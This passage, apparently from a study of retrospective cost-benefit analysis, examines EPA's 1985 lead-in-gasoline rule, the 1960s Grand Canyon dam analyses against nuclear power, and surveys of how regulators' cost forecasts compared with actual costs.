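- Screening data on Black children in Chicago gave a coefficient of 2.08, almost the same as the national one.
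- Adults' blood lead fell by 37% and children's by 42%. Less exposure to old paint could not explain this, because adults rarely eat paint.
- When the economists added a simple time trend, the effect of gasoline fell by 23% but remained strong.

An experiment in Turin, Italy, supported the link between lead in gasoline and lead in blood without relying on trends. Researchers changed the isotopes of the lead in local gasoline and found the same change in residents' blood. They attributed at least 6 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood to gasoline.

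For children, EPA used a threshold of 25 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. The Centers for Disease Control recommended follow-up tests and possible treatment at that level, which it had recently lowered from 30. The economists predicted that the rule would keep 172,000 children below the threshold in 1986. They valued each case at $3,500, with $900 for medical care and $2,600 for extra schooling, for a total of about $600 million. The schooling figure is an average that assumes a fifth of these children would need three years of part-time help. The economists did not count lasting damage to intelligence or any benefit to children who would have been below the threshold anyway.

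Adults came into the analysis through blood pressure. Two new studies based on NHANES II had found that men with more lead in their blood had higher blood pressure. EPA combined this result with long-running studies of heart disease to predict the effects for men aged 40 to 59 in 1986:

| Effect avoided | Cases | Value per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 1,804,000 | $220 | $397 million |
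| Heart attacks | 5,350 | $60,000 | $321 million |
| Strokes | 1,115 | $44,000 | $49 million |
| Deaths | 5,160 | $1 million | $5,160 million |

Deaths make up 87% of the total, so the total depends heavily on the value of a statistical life. EPA's guidelines at the time allowed values from $400,000 to $7 million. The estimates for heart attacks, strokes and deaths covered only white men, because the heart studies had included few other people.

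The remaining benefits concerned cars. A 1983 survey found that drivers were putting leaded gasoline into 15.5% of the cars that required unleaded, mainly because it was cheaper. This "misfueling" destroyed the cars' catalytic converters. The rule would make leaded gasoline more expensive to produce than unleaded, and EPA assumed that misfueling would fall by 80%, which would reduce smog. Lead also corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs and oil. The economists estimated maintenance savings of $17 a year for a car driven 10,000 miles.

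The table gives the totals in millions of 1983 dollars. The present values use a discount rate of 10%.

| | 1986 | Present value, 1985–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Children's medical care and schooling | 600 | 2,546 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 | 27,462 |
| Pollutants other than lead | 222 | 1,114 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 | 4,077 |
| Fuel economy | 187 | 788 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** | **35,987** |
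| Refining costs | 608 | 2,619 |
| **Net benefits** | **7,213** | **33,368** |
| **Net benefits without blood pressure** | **1,316** | **5,906** |

### What the 1985 result depended on

The blood-pressure benefits are by far the largest item, but Schwartz and colleagues state that EPA did not rely on them when it set the limit, because other scientists had not had time to review the studies. They included the figures for information and as evidence for a possible total ban. For the same reason, EPA asked the public for more evidence on blood pressure when it announced the rule. Ackerman and colleagues, however, take the inclusion of these benefits as a sign of EPA's confidence.

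Excluding the blood pressure benefits, benefits are still about three times costs, but nearly half of them are savings on car maintenance. Children's health benefits alone are $600 million, compared with costs of $608 million. The maintenance savings are open to doubt because owners who wanted them could already buy unleaded gasoline. EPA answered that drivers did not know about these savings. According to EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985), regular leaded gasoline was seven cents a gallon cheaper than unleaded, but misfueling cost owners about 19 cents a gallon in poorer performance and extra repairs.

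Without the maintenance savings or the blood-pressure benefits, the rule would still have a net benefit of $402 million for 1986. If misfueling also continued at its old rate, the net benefit would be $142 million.

Maintenance savings matter more to the choice of the strictest limit. Going from 0.20 to 0.10 grams added $141 million to the 1986 cost and only $37 million to the benefits for children. Maintenance savings added $172 million, more than half of the extra benefits outside blood pressure. An analyst who doubted those savings could reasonably have argued for stopping at 0.20 grams, unless the blood-pressure findings held up.

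EPA's cost estimate covered almost nothing except refining. The main possible omission was damage to older engines, whose valve seats might wear out without lead. Such wear appeared rare in normal use. The US Army had switched 7,600 vehicles to unleaded fuel for three years and found three cases. EPA still kept the limit at 0.10 grams instead of zero to protect older engines. Farm machinery remained a concern in Congress, whose investigative agency, GAO (1986), examined how far EPA had considered it.

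### Lutter's objection

Randall Lutter, an economist who had worked at the White House budget office, argued in 2000 that EPA had overstated the value of reducing children's exposure to lead, perhaps by a factor of eight. He held that society should not value lower lead levels more than individuals do, so he used spending on chelation, a drug treatment that removes lead from the body, to estimate what parents would pay.

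Ackerman and colleagues, who report the argument, answer that chelation is proven to work only for severe poisoning. Parents of children with moderate lead levels have little reason to buy it, so their low spending is weak evidence of how much they value their children's health. This reply is strong, because a parent who would pay nothing for a treatment that would not help might still pay a great deal to prevent the exposure.

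Lutter's factor of eight would not have reversed the 1985 decision in any case. It reduces the children's benefit from $600 million to $75 million, which still leaves a net benefit of about $790 million, excluding blood pressure benefits. Costs would exceed benefits only if one also rejected the maintenance savings. But Ackerman and colleagues are right that a less sympathetic administration could have combined several such choices and reported a loss.

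### Could EPA have done the analysis in 1973?

Ackerman and colleagues argue that the 1985 analysis depended on the earlier rule. The analysis required an estimate of the link between gasoline and blood lead, which EPA could measure because lead use had fallen sharply during a national blood survey. That fall was the result of regulations that nobody had justified by cost-benefit analysis. Regulators cannot normally remove most of a pollutant to learn whether they should remove the rest.

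Carlin replies that in 1973 EPA could have assumed reasonable values, used other data, or described the benefits without numbers. Carlin calls the likely result of a cost-benefit analysis using 1973 data "uncertain" and the result using current data favorable, since the first large cut in a pollutant normally costs less per unit and does more good than the final one.

A break-even analysis shows how much an analyst would have had to assume for the benefits to equal the costs. According to *Motor gasoline supply and demand 1967--1978*, Americans bought 2.6 billion barrels of gasoline in 1977, or 109 billion gallons, and sales in 1973 were somewhat lower. At about 100 billion gallons, a tenth of a cent per gallon comes to $100 million a year, the upper end of EPA's forecast. The lower figure in the table is EPA's $75 million. The values per child come from the 1985 analysis, converted to 1973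 dollars.

| Benefit counted | Value per case | Cases needed a year |
|---|---|---|
| Children who avoid treatment | $400 | 190,000–250,000 |
| Children who avoid treatment and extra schooling | $1,560 | 48,000–64,000 |
| Deaths, at EPA's late-1990s value | $1.63 million | 46–61 |
| Deaths, at the early-1970s value | $200,000 | 375–500 |

These thresholds are low for a pollutant to which the whole country was exposed. The United States had around 20 million children under six, so to meet the threshold on the second line, the rule would have had to help roughly one in 300 to 400 of them each year. Most of the benefit would also have come within a few years, so discounting matters much less than for vinyl chloride. EPA already believed that a significant part of the urban population, especially children, was taking in too much lead.

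But the analyst would have had no good way to show that the rule would reach even these numbers. The analyst lacked an estimate of how much blood lead falls when gasoline contains less lead, and the industry maintained that the effect was small. A skeptical reviewer could have cited EPA's own concession in January 1973 and entered a figure near zero. Someone who counted only inhaled lead would also have missed the lead that settles in dust and on food. Carlin's "uncertain" therefore describes the result fairly. Given that uncertainty, a strict requirement to prove net benefits might have blocked the rule, which is Ackerman and colleagues' main point.

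The further claim that the evidence could not have existed without the 1973 rule is too strong. Catalytic converters would have reduced lead use in the late 1970s anyway, although they too resulted from regulation. Blood lead also rose and fell with the seasons, so a large enough survey could have detected the effect of gasoline without any long-term decline. The Turin experiment did not depend on a US rule either. EPA lacked a national blood survey in 1973 and would have had to wait several years for one, while refiners went on using more than 200,000 tons of lead a year.

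In hindsight, the 1973 rule's benefits appear to have been well above its costs. By the rough estimate above, the rule cut lead by about 0.46 grams per gallon more than the converters would have done alone, or 46 billion grams a year. The 1985 rule removed around 40 billion grams in 1986. EPA's 1973 cost forecast was $170 million to $225 million in 1983 dollars, about a third of the cost of the 1985 rule. If each gram removed helped children as much as it did in 1986, the benefit was close to $700 million a year, around three or four times the forecast cost, excluding any effect on adults.

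### Refiners' costs and the trade in lead rights

The 1982 rule had created one of the first large markets in pollution rights. A refinery could exceed the limit if it paid another to stay below it. With the limit at 1.10 grams, a refinery could make a million gallons at 1.3 grams by buying rights from one that made the same amount at 0.9. Total lead stayed the same, and the refineries that could replace lead most cheaply removed more of it. EPA Journal reported in 1985 that about three-quarters of refineries bought or sold rights in a typical quarter, and that they traded more than 10% of all the lead allowed.

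In 1985 EPA added "banking", which let refiners use less lead than the limit that year and save the difference for 1986 or 1987. Schwartz and colleagues modeled two patterns of banking. In the more gradual one, refiners would cut lead earlier than the rule required and then average 0.30 grams in 1986 instead of 0.10. Banking lowered the forecast cost for 1985 to 1987 from $1,105 million to $932 million under one pattern and $879 million under the other, a saving of 16% to 20%. They thought the true saving would be larger, because their model did not include equipment breakdowns or unexpected demand. The official cost figures for the rule exclude banking, so they should be somewhat too high if the refinery model was otherwise correct.

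Refiners' actual spending is harder to determine. Carlin believes EPA understood the costs fairly well. In *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I*, a 2002 review of environmental laws, Freeman attributes about 8% of the Clean Air Act's benefits from 1970 to 1990 to the removal of lead, mostly after 1985. Those benefits would far exceed the costs even if removing lead accounted for all spending on vehicle pollution control, and Freeman thinks its share was no more than 10%. But Freeman takes that share from the 1985 analysis, so the review does not independently check the cost forecast, though it is good evidence that the decision was right.

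### Blood lead after 1985

The forecast for blood lead was fairly accurate. In *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (1994), Pirkle, Brody and colleagues compared NHANES II with the first phase of the next national survey, which ran from 1988 to 1991. Average blood lead among people aged 1 to 74 had fallen from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per deciliter. EPA had estimated that gasoline accounted for about 9 micrograms in the late 1970s, which is close to this fall of 10. Gasoline was not responsible for the whole decline, because food companies also stopped using lead solder in most cans during those years.

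The 1985 analysis based every lead-related benefit on the coefficient linking lead in gasoline to lead in blood. If that coefficient had been half as large, blood lead could hardly have fallen so far without some other very large reduction in exposure.

### Later evidence of harm

Later research found harm at blood lead levels below 10 micrograms, where EPA had counted no benefit in its 1985 totals. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies that had followed them since birth or infancy. After adjusting for the mother's IQ, the home environment and other factors, they found that IQ was about seven points lower at a blood lead level of 30 micrograms than at 2.4. More than half of that loss occurred below 10 micrograms. EPA later began to count such losses, and in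 2008 it estimated that a stricter standard for lead in outdoor air could raise the population's total IQ by about 400,000 points.

*Low-Level Lead Exposure and Mortality in US Adults* (Lanphear, Rauch and colleagues, 2018) followed 14,289 people whose blood lead was measured between 1988 and 1994. Those with 6.7 micrograms per deciliter were 37% more likely to die during the study than those with 1.0, after adjustment for smoking, income and other risks. People with high blood lead also tend to be poorer and to smoke more, and the adjustment may not fully remove the effect of these differences.

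Racing fuel was exempt from the ban on leaded gasoline, and NASCAR used leaded fuel until 2007. In *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality*, Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021) compared counties with racetracks to other counties before and after NASCAR switched to unleaded fuel. Lead in the air, the share of children with elevated blood lead and deaths among older people all fell near the tracks after the switch. Poverty and smoking habits are unlikely to have changed near racetracks at the same time, so they probably don't explain these declines. The study supports EPA's decision to take adult deaths seriously, but it does not test the 1985 figure of 5,160 deaths or show that blood pressure was the cause.

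The evidence on crime is weaker. Children with high lead exposure tend to be more impulsive, and several researchers have suggested that the removal of lead explains much of the fall in US crime in the 1990s. Reyes (2007), in *Environmental Policy as Social Policy?*, compared states where lead in gasoline declined at different rates, and attributed a 56% drop in violent crime to the decline in lead. Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, combined 542 estimates from 24 studies and found signs that journals were more likely to publish large effects than small ones. After correcting for this bias, they concluded that lower lead exposure might account for 7% to 28% of the fall in US homicides. EPA's economists included no benefits from reduced crime in their 1985 estimate, so even the low end of that range would add to the total they reported.

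## The Grand Canyon dams: a decision that rested on a wrong price forecast

In the 1960s, two economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, compared two dams planned for the Grand Canyon with nuclear plants. They expected nuclear plants to cost about $665 per kilowatt of capacity in 2003 dollars, but those finished in 1983 or later cost an average of $4,586. Their forecast was far too low, whereas the 1974 cost forecast for vinyl chloride was several times too high. The low forecast made the dams look like a bad investment and helped their opponents defeat them.

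Ackerman and colleagues conclude that the analysis was right for the wrong reasons. Alan Carlin, one of the two economists, argues in a reply written almost 40 years after the analysis that an analyst can only use the prices of the time. That is a fair defense of the analysts, but it does not show that the dams were the more expensive source of power.

### The proposal

The dams were part of the Central Arizona Project, a plan to pump water from the Colorado River over the mountains to Phoenix and Tucson. The aqueduct would cost billions of dollars and use a great deal of electricity. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge, usually treated all the works in a river basin as one project, so that revenue from profitable power dams could cover the losses on water schemes.

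By 1963 the Bureau had used most of the best sites on the river. It proposed building Marble Canyon Dam just upstream of Grand Canyon National Park and Bridge Canyon Dam, later renamed Hualapai Dam, downstream of the park. Marble Canyon Dam would have flooded about 40 miles of the canyon. The reservoir behind Bridge Canyon Dam would have been 94 miles long, covering the river's whole course through Grand Canyon National Monument and 13 miles of it inside the park. The Sierra Club, an environmental organization, led a national campaign against both dams.

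### How the Bureau measured the benefit

The Bureau assumed that if it did not build a dam, someone would build another plant to generate the same electricity. The benefit of the dam was therefore the cost of that other plant:

Benefit-cost ratio = yearly cost of the alternative plant / yearly cost of the dam

Analysts measured a dam's benefits by what it would cost to generate the same power another way, then added small sums for fishing and recreation on the reservoir. This method avoids deciding what electricity is worth, but the result depends heavily on which alternative the analyst picks. The Bureau picked fossil-fuel plants and got benefit-cost ratios of 2.0 and 1.7, meaning the dams would cost only 50% to 60% as much as the plants.

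Carlin and Hoehn (1966), in *Is the Marble Canyon Project Economically Justified?*, objected that the project should be compared with the cheapest alternative, which they believed was nuclear power. The Bureau answered that agencies usually used the "most likely" alternative, and that utilities in the region were still investing in conventional plants. Carlin and Hoehn thought this wording let an agency choose whichever alternative suited it.

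They also criticized the Bureau for apparently using a higher interest rate for the alternative than for the dam. According to Carlin (1967), in *The Grand Canyon Controversy, or, How Reclamation Justifies the Unjustifiable*, federal guidelines encouraged this by requiring agencies to charge their own projects 3⅛% and the alternative a "likely" rate. The alternative's cost counts as the dam's benefit, so a higher rate for the alternative increases that benefit. In Carlin and Hoehn's later figures for Hualapai, the benefit-cost ratio is 0.61 with 3⅛% for both the dam and the nuclear plants, and 0.52 with 5% for both. With 5% for the nuclear plants and 3⅛% for the dam, it would have been 0.73.

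### Carlin and Hoehn's two versions

For the 1966 version, Carlin and Hoehn used General Electric's list of "turn-key" prices, at which the company would deliver a complete reactor plant for a fixed sum. A 600-megawatt plant to replace Marble Canyon was listed at $81.2 million, or about $135 per kilowatt in the money of the time. They thought this was too high because buyers were getting discounts. General Electric had just sold an 800-megawatt reactor for $79 million, when the price based on its list would have been $90.6 million. The first benefit-cost ratios were 0.95 for Marble Canyon and 0.86 for Hualapai, so both dams narrowly failed.

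Late in 1966 General Electric stopped offering turn-key plants and raised its prices for reactor equipment. In *The Grand Canyon Controversy--1967*, Carlin and Hoehn (1967) therefore assumed higher construction costs, averaging $144 per kilowatt for the nuclear plants that would replace Hualapai and $150 for the one that would replace Marble Canyon. The dams' benefit-cost ratios fell to 0.61 for Hualapai and 0.76 for Marble Canyon, even though higher nuclear costs should have raised them.

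Two other changes explain most of the fall in Hualapai's ratio. The 1966 version had assumed that the nuclear plants would generate power only during the hours when the dams would. In practice, utilities would run the nuclear plants around the clock, because their fuel was cheap, and save money by using older plants less. Carlin and Hoehn credited the nuclear plants with half of that saving, which reduced their net cost by about $5 million a year. They also charged the dam $4.6 million a year for water that would evaporate from its reservoir. Without these two changes, the ratio would have been about 0.92.

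### How much depended on the price of reactors

The nuclear plants' construction cost was the largest item in the dams' benefits. The table shows the results of the 1967 calculation with other construction costs and everything else unchanged. A ratio above 1 favors the dam. All the costs per kilowatt come from Ackerman and colleagues and are in 2003 dollars.

| Nuclear construction cost per kilowatt | Hualapai, 3⅛% | Marble Canyon, 3⅛% | Hualapai, 5% | Marble Canyon, 5% |
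|---|---|---|---|---|
| $665 (Carlin and Hoehn, 1967) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| $838 (forecasts of 1969–72) | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| $1,538 (forecasts of 1973–74) | 1.09 | 1.27 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| $2,608 (Palo Verde, Arizona, finished 1988) | 1.68 | 1.89 | 1.51 | 1.60 |
| $4,586 (average of plants finished from 1983) | 2.77 | 3.04 | 2.51 | 2.60 |

Ackerman and colleagues say that the forecasts of 1969–72 would have eliminated most or all of nuclear power's advantage. That is true of the 1966 version, in which the dams failed by 5% and 14%, but not of the 1967 version. At an interest rate of 3⅛%, reactors would have had to cost 1.6 times the assumed figure for Marble Canyon to pass, and 2.1 times for Hualapai. The forecasts of 1973–74 were high enough for both dams to pass at 3⅛%, but at 5% the result was close to even.

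The last row overstates the case for the dams. If planners had known that reactors would cost so much, nuclear power would no longer have been the cheapest alternative, and they would have gone back to comparing the dams with fossil-fuel plants. The Bureau's ratios of 2.0 and 1.7 do not settle that comparison, because the Bureau seems to have used unequal interest rates. The table also compares actual reactor costs with forecast dam costs, and large dams often run over budget too. Still, at Palo Verde's cost and a 3⅛% rate, nuclear power would have been cheaper only if the dams' construction costs had roughly doubled.

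### Why the forecast was so low

Almost everyone made the same mistake. Forecasts from 1963 to 1968 averaged $657 per kilowatt, nearly identical to Carlin and Hoehn's figure. The average plant that utilities ordered in 1964–66 was more than three times as large as any in operation, and the industry expected the larger size to lower costs. Instead, a series of accidents and newly discovered hazards forced expensive design changes.

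The turn-key prices were also below the cost of building the plants. General Electric and Westinghouse, its main competitor, took significant losses on 14 turn-key plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017). Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes the fixed-price plants as loss leaders that General Electric sold to gain the lead in a new market. When the offers ended, the utilities and their customers took on the risk of cost overruns, as AIER (2026), a free-market institute, points out.

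The many orders for nuclear plants reassured the analysts. In 1966, an engineering firm working for an Arizona state commission had concluded that nuclear plants would contribute less money to the water project than the dams would. In *What the Parsons Study Really Says About Nuclear Power Economics*, Hoehn found real errors in that report, such as counting the cost of financing the fuel twice. But Hoehn also argued that the report had to be wrong because private utilities had ordered more than 20 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity in two years. If the report's figures were right, the utilities had made "a miscalculation unparalleled in the history of private sector investment decisions".

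The utilities had badly underestimated the cost of reactors. WISE International's *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, a campaign group's summary of federal data, reports that reactors begun in 1966–67 cost twice their original estimates. Those begun in 1968–69 cost more than three times what builders had projected for the 1966–67 group. The utilities' orders were weak evidence of what reactors would cost because the buyers had all relied on similar prices and had no experience with plants of that size.

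### Carlin's reply

Carlin says the 1966 analysis used offers that would have obliged the supplier to build the plants at the stated price, whatever happened to costs later. By 1967 those offers were gone, so the analysts used the best information they could find on component prices. Carlin calls cost-benefit analysis a "snapshot" and argues that it would not have been prudent to guess that prices would soar. Carlin concedes that if the Bureau had proposed the dams again later, an analysis with nuclear power as the alternative would probably have favored them.

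The argument about turn-key offers is partly right, because a buyer who signed such a contract in 1966 would have paid the listed price. But nobody signed one to replace the dams, which could not have been ready before 1973. A contract would also have fixed only part of the cost. Carlin and Hoehn assumed the dams would last 100 years and the reactors 30, so their estimate included replacement reactors, which they priced the same as the first.

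By their own standard, the turn-key price was also too low, even in 1966. They wanted to measure costs and benefits to the nation, so they refused to treat the Bureau's ability to sell power at a profit as proof that a dam was worthwhile. A reactor sold at a loss also costs the nation more than its price, since the manufacturer's shareholders pay the difference.

The 1967 version had none of this protection. Carlin and Hoehn knew that contract prices were rising, and they said they had deliberately overstated nuclear costs to avoid any dispute. Their figure was about 20% above an estimate by an executive at a large utility, after adjusting for differences in what it covered. That margin would have been sensible for a familiar technology, but it was thin for plants much larger than any yet in operation. They tested the effect of a higher interest rate but did not report how expensive reactors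 would have to become for the dams to pass. Reporting this would have shown readers in 1967 that the conclusion depended on reactor costs, though they might well have dismissed a doubling as implausible.

Carlin also says that an analysis with current data would still reject the dams, because it should keep 1960s prices. Yet Carlin accepts that a retrospective study may use later evidence of what an action would have cost at the time. Much of the rise in reactor costs seems to be evidence of this kind, since builders discovered what a safe large reactor required. But AIER blames part of the overruns and delays on "activist regulation", and costs caused by later policy are harder to count as part of a reactor's true cost in 1967.

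Carlin has the stronger argument on the approval test, because a comparison with nuclear power using the information available in 1967 went against the dams. Ackerman and colleagues are right about accuracy, and probably right that the dams would have supplied cheaper power than reactors. But their claim that cost-benefit analysis "would have gotten the answer wrong" applies better to the Bureau's official analysis than to Carlin and Hoehn's.

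In early 1967 the Johnson administration gave up both dams and proposed to buy power from thermal plants instead. In 1968 Congress approved the aqueduct without the dams.

### The missing value of the canyon

Both sides assigned no value to the canyon itself. The Bureau said it left out damage to the scenery because some people thought a dam would not harm the canyon's beauty or might even improve it. Carlin and Hoehn thought the loss was real but could not put a dollar value on it. They listed it among the omissions that favored the dams, along with the loss of boat trips through the canyon. They estimated that ending the trips could cost about $0.2 million a year, assuming 1,000 people a year would each lose $175 worth of enjoyment or profit.

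Including a value for the canyon would have strengthened Carlin and Hoehn's finding that the dams cost too much. A large enough value would have reversed the Bureau's finding in favor of the dams. Carlin and Hoehn's conclusion would then also have held despite their error about nuclear costs.

At Palo Verde's construction cost and 3⅛% interest, the two dams together would have saved about $32 million a year in 1966 dollars compared with nuclear power. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, that was 16 cents per person per year, or about 75 cents in 2003 dollars. At the average cost of plants finished from 1983 on, the saving was less than $2 per person. If keeping these stretches of canyon free of dams was worth more than that a year to the average American, the dams would fail a cost-benefit test even with the true cost of reactors.

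Most of those people would never see the places the dams would have flooded. People can value something they may never visit or use, and economists call this existence value. Since nobody buys or sells it, researchers usually ask people in surveys how much they would pay to protect the place. In the 1990s a consulting firm tried to find out what Americans would pay to restore the Grand Canyon's ecosystem, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the attempt had angered economists and environmentalists.

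One objection is that survey answers vary too much. Ackerman and colleagues cite a review in which similar questions about major national parks produced values that differed between studies by a factor of almost 100. People answering a survey do not have to pay, and they have no experience of buying such a thing. A survey about the dams would have the added difficulty of measuring the loss from flooding parts of the canyon rather than the value of the whole.

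Ackerman and colleagues have a more basic objection. They ask readers who want to preserve the canyon to imagine a study that values it at 20% less than the benefits of damming it. They argue that few would then agree to the dams and most would insist that the study had undervalued the canyon, in which case the estimate would not affect their decision.

This shows that a survey is unlikely to persuade people who have made up their minds, but a government also has to decide on behalf of people who have not. It may not need a precise figure. Even if the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest, the survey can settle the question if the lowest is above the break-even amount, and 75 cents a year is a low break-even amount for a place as famous as the Grand Canyon. For a less well-known canyon, or a dam with larger savings, the break-even amount could easily fall within the range, and the survey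 would then be of little help.

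## How far cost estimates have missed across many rules

The forecasts for vinyl chloride and nuclear plants missed in opposite directions. Single cases like these cannot show whether regulators usually err in one direction. In 1998 the White House budget office remarked that industry representatives and think tanks generally called official cost estimates too low, while public interest groups and federal agencies called them too high. In 2012 EPA's preliminary study of its own rules suggested that it had overestimated costs. AGC, a trade group for construction contractors, replied in *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012) that its own experience over ten years was "the exact opposite".

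To test cost estimates, researchers have surveyed rules whose costs were estimated both before and after the rules took effect. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten such surveys and found none in which underestimates outnumbered overestimates. The pattern is weaker for agencies' estimates than for industry's, and weaker for cost per unit than for total cost. Simpson, an economist at EPA, also argues that the pattern does not prove bias.

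### The first surveys of agency forecasts

The consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett carried out the earliest known survey for EPA in 1980. The firm compared forecasts of capital spending on pollution control under five rules from the 1970s with the spending that companies later reported. EPA's forecasts were too high for three of the five rules, and they ranged from 26% below reported spending to 156% above it.

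The spending figures came partly from a Census Bureau survey that asked companies for their total spending on air or water pollution control. Harrington and colleagues point out that these totals cannot be broken down by rule. A company that bought equipment because of a state law, or for its own reasons, would have reported that spending too.

Harrington and colleagues looked for better evidence in 1999. They consulted more than 50 experts. They accepted a rule only if a competent agency had forecast its cost and someone, usually an independent researcher, had later studied the actual cost in some detail. Several experts were sure that such studies existed for particular rules, but the team could not find them. The final sample had 25 rules: ten from EPA, eight from OSHA, four from California and three from other countries.

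They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's stated range, or within 25% of a single-number forecast. They applied this test separately to the amount of pollution or exposure removed, the cost per unit and the total cost:

| | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
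| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

According to the paper's abstract, six estimates of total cost were too low. The detailed results list only two, for a ban on the pesticide aldicarb and a safety rule for the powered platforms used on tall buildings. Six is the number of estimates of cost per unit that were too low. The version that Harrington and colleagues published in 2000 had a larger sample of 28 rules, and its estimates of total cost were too high for 14 and too low for three.

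The twelve overestimates of unit cost are unevenly spread across regulators. EPA's forecasts were too high for three rules and too low for four, and OSHA's were too high for three and too low for two, so together the two agencies overestimated six times and underestimated six times. The other six overestimates came from just seven rules issued by California and the foreign governments.

Eight of the 25 rules used a market incentive, such as tradable pollution permits or a charge for driving into a city center, and the agency overestimated unit cost for seven of them. For the other 17 rules, its estimate was too high for five, too low for six and accurate for six.

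Even without the market-based rules, more forecasts of total cost were too high (eight) than too low (two). But for four of those eight, firms complied in a very different way from what the agency had assumed, or did not fully comply. The clearest example is OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million, but they spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they had not done everything the standard required. Workers may therefore have gotten less protection than the standard was meant to provide.

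Forecasts of total cost may have improved over time. Of the federal rules studied, all five issued before White House review expanded in 1981 had forecasts that were too high. For the 13 later rules, five forecasts were too high, two were too low, four were accurate, and the results for two were unclear. Forecasts of unit costs showed no such improvement.

None of these comparisons covers indirect costs, which people often have in mind when they say that agencies underestimate. Models of the whole economy suggest that the long-run cost of regulation is 30% to 50% higher than what firms spend directly. The direct spending that firms report may also misstate what regulation costs them. One study of the steel industry found that each dollar of reported spending on pollution control raised total costs by as much as $12, while a study of 11 industries put the increase at 80 cents. A forecast can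 therefore closely match reported spending and still differ greatly from what the rule cost society.

### Later studies of EPA rules

EPA has studied few of its own rules after the fact. According to GAO's 1999 report *Environmental Protection*, this is because EPA has to analyze major rules in advance but not afterwards, and officials said they had spent their limited resources on the required analyses.

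In 2014 the agency published four case studies covering five rules, and the studies also appeared in a special journal issue, *Retrospective Analysis of the Costs of EPA Regulations*. The results were mixed:

- For the "Cluster Rule", which limited air and water pollution from pulp and paper mills, capital costs were 55% lower than EPA had forecast. With other baselines the difference ranged from 30% to 100%.
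- A second rule for pulp mills let each mill meet a single limit for all its units combined. About a quarter of the mills did so, and their capital costs were about 25% below the forecast.
- Methyl bromide is a soil fumigant that governments were phasing out. EPA probably overestimated what California strawberry growers would lose if it refused them an exemption.
- For the limit on arsenic in drinking water, the researchers could not say whether the forecast of unit cost was too high or too low.
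- For locomotive emissions, unit costs were at first higher than EPA had predicted.

The locomotive case shows that unit cost may be a poor guide to total cost. According to *A retrospective assessment of the costs of EPA's 1998 Locomotive Emission Standards*, by Elizabeth Kopits, railroads bought more new long-distance locomotives in 2000–2009 than EPA had expected but rebuilt fewer old ones, so the total cost remains uncertain. The evidence was also thin because Kopits had to rely mainly on the opinions of industry experts. EPA (2014) called the evidence from all four case studies "insufficient to draw broad conclusions" about how it estimates costs.

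In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) set a higher standard of evidence than the earlier surveys. They started from 52 papers and kept 28 peer-reviewed studies, which covered 13 significant EPA rules. They then gave each study's data and methods separate scores for assessing compliance methods, prices, unit cost and total cost.

They could judge whether EPA's estimate of total cost was too high, too low or about right for only three of the 13 rules. EPA had probably overestimated the cost of the Cluster Rule and of a 2004 rule on toxic emissions from car painting. Its forecast for the first years of the acid rain program, in which power plants traded permits to emit sulfur dioxide, was about right. EPA had expected a yearly cost of $700 million to $1.5 billion in 1995 dollars, and later estimates were $700 million to $900 million.

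More studies dealt with unit cost. EPA's estimates were probably too high for four rules and too low for two, and the evidence was unclear for two others. Several of these findings cover only some of the regulated firms. For example, the evidence on EPA's program for testing and repairing polluting cars comes only from Arizona. Fraas and colleagues decline to say whether EPA's forecasts are generally too high or too low. They are more confident about how firms complied, which differed from EPA's expectations for ten of the 13 rules.

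Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, ran a separate project with nine case studies and 34 comparisons across 24 rules. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports "a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits". The finding on costs rests on few cases, because many of the comparisons are about pollution, illness or land use. Fraas and colleagues count only two studies in the project that examined the costs of EPA rules after the fact.

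One of the project's cost studies examined efficiency standards for five types of household appliance. For all five, buyers paid less for efficient models than the Department of Energy had predicted. But the researchers did not separate the effect of the standards from technical progress that would have happened anyway, so some of the difference may not reflect an error in forecasting what the standards would cost.

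### European and Canadian evidence

Simpson summarizes several surveys from outside the United States. In one, MacLeod and colleagues (2006) studied eight British regulations for the UK environment ministry, using the same 25% threshold for accuracy as Harrington and colleagues. The government had overestimated the cost of five, underestimated the cost of two and got one about right.

Oosterhuis and colleagues (2006) examined six European Union environmental laws for the European Commission and found usable figures for five. The forecasts were at least twice the later cost for four of these laws and close to it for the fifth.

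The most accurate forecasts came from the Netherlands. A 1989 report estimated the cost of eight measures in the first Dutch national environmental plan, and a government institute later estimated their actual cost. Five of the eight forecasts were too high, but only one was as much as double the later estimate. Together, the eight forecasts came to a little over €12 billion, 13% above the later estimate. Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the good statistics available in the Netherlands.

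An estimate of total cost can also be accurate because large errors in its parts cancel out. In 1988 the province of Ontario expected a program for monitoring industrial wastewater to cost 43.6 million Canadian dollars. It cost 50.9 million, which Harrington and colleagues count as accurate. But the forecast for metal mines was about 248% too high, and electric power companies paid almost twice what the province had expected.

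### Industry's forecasts

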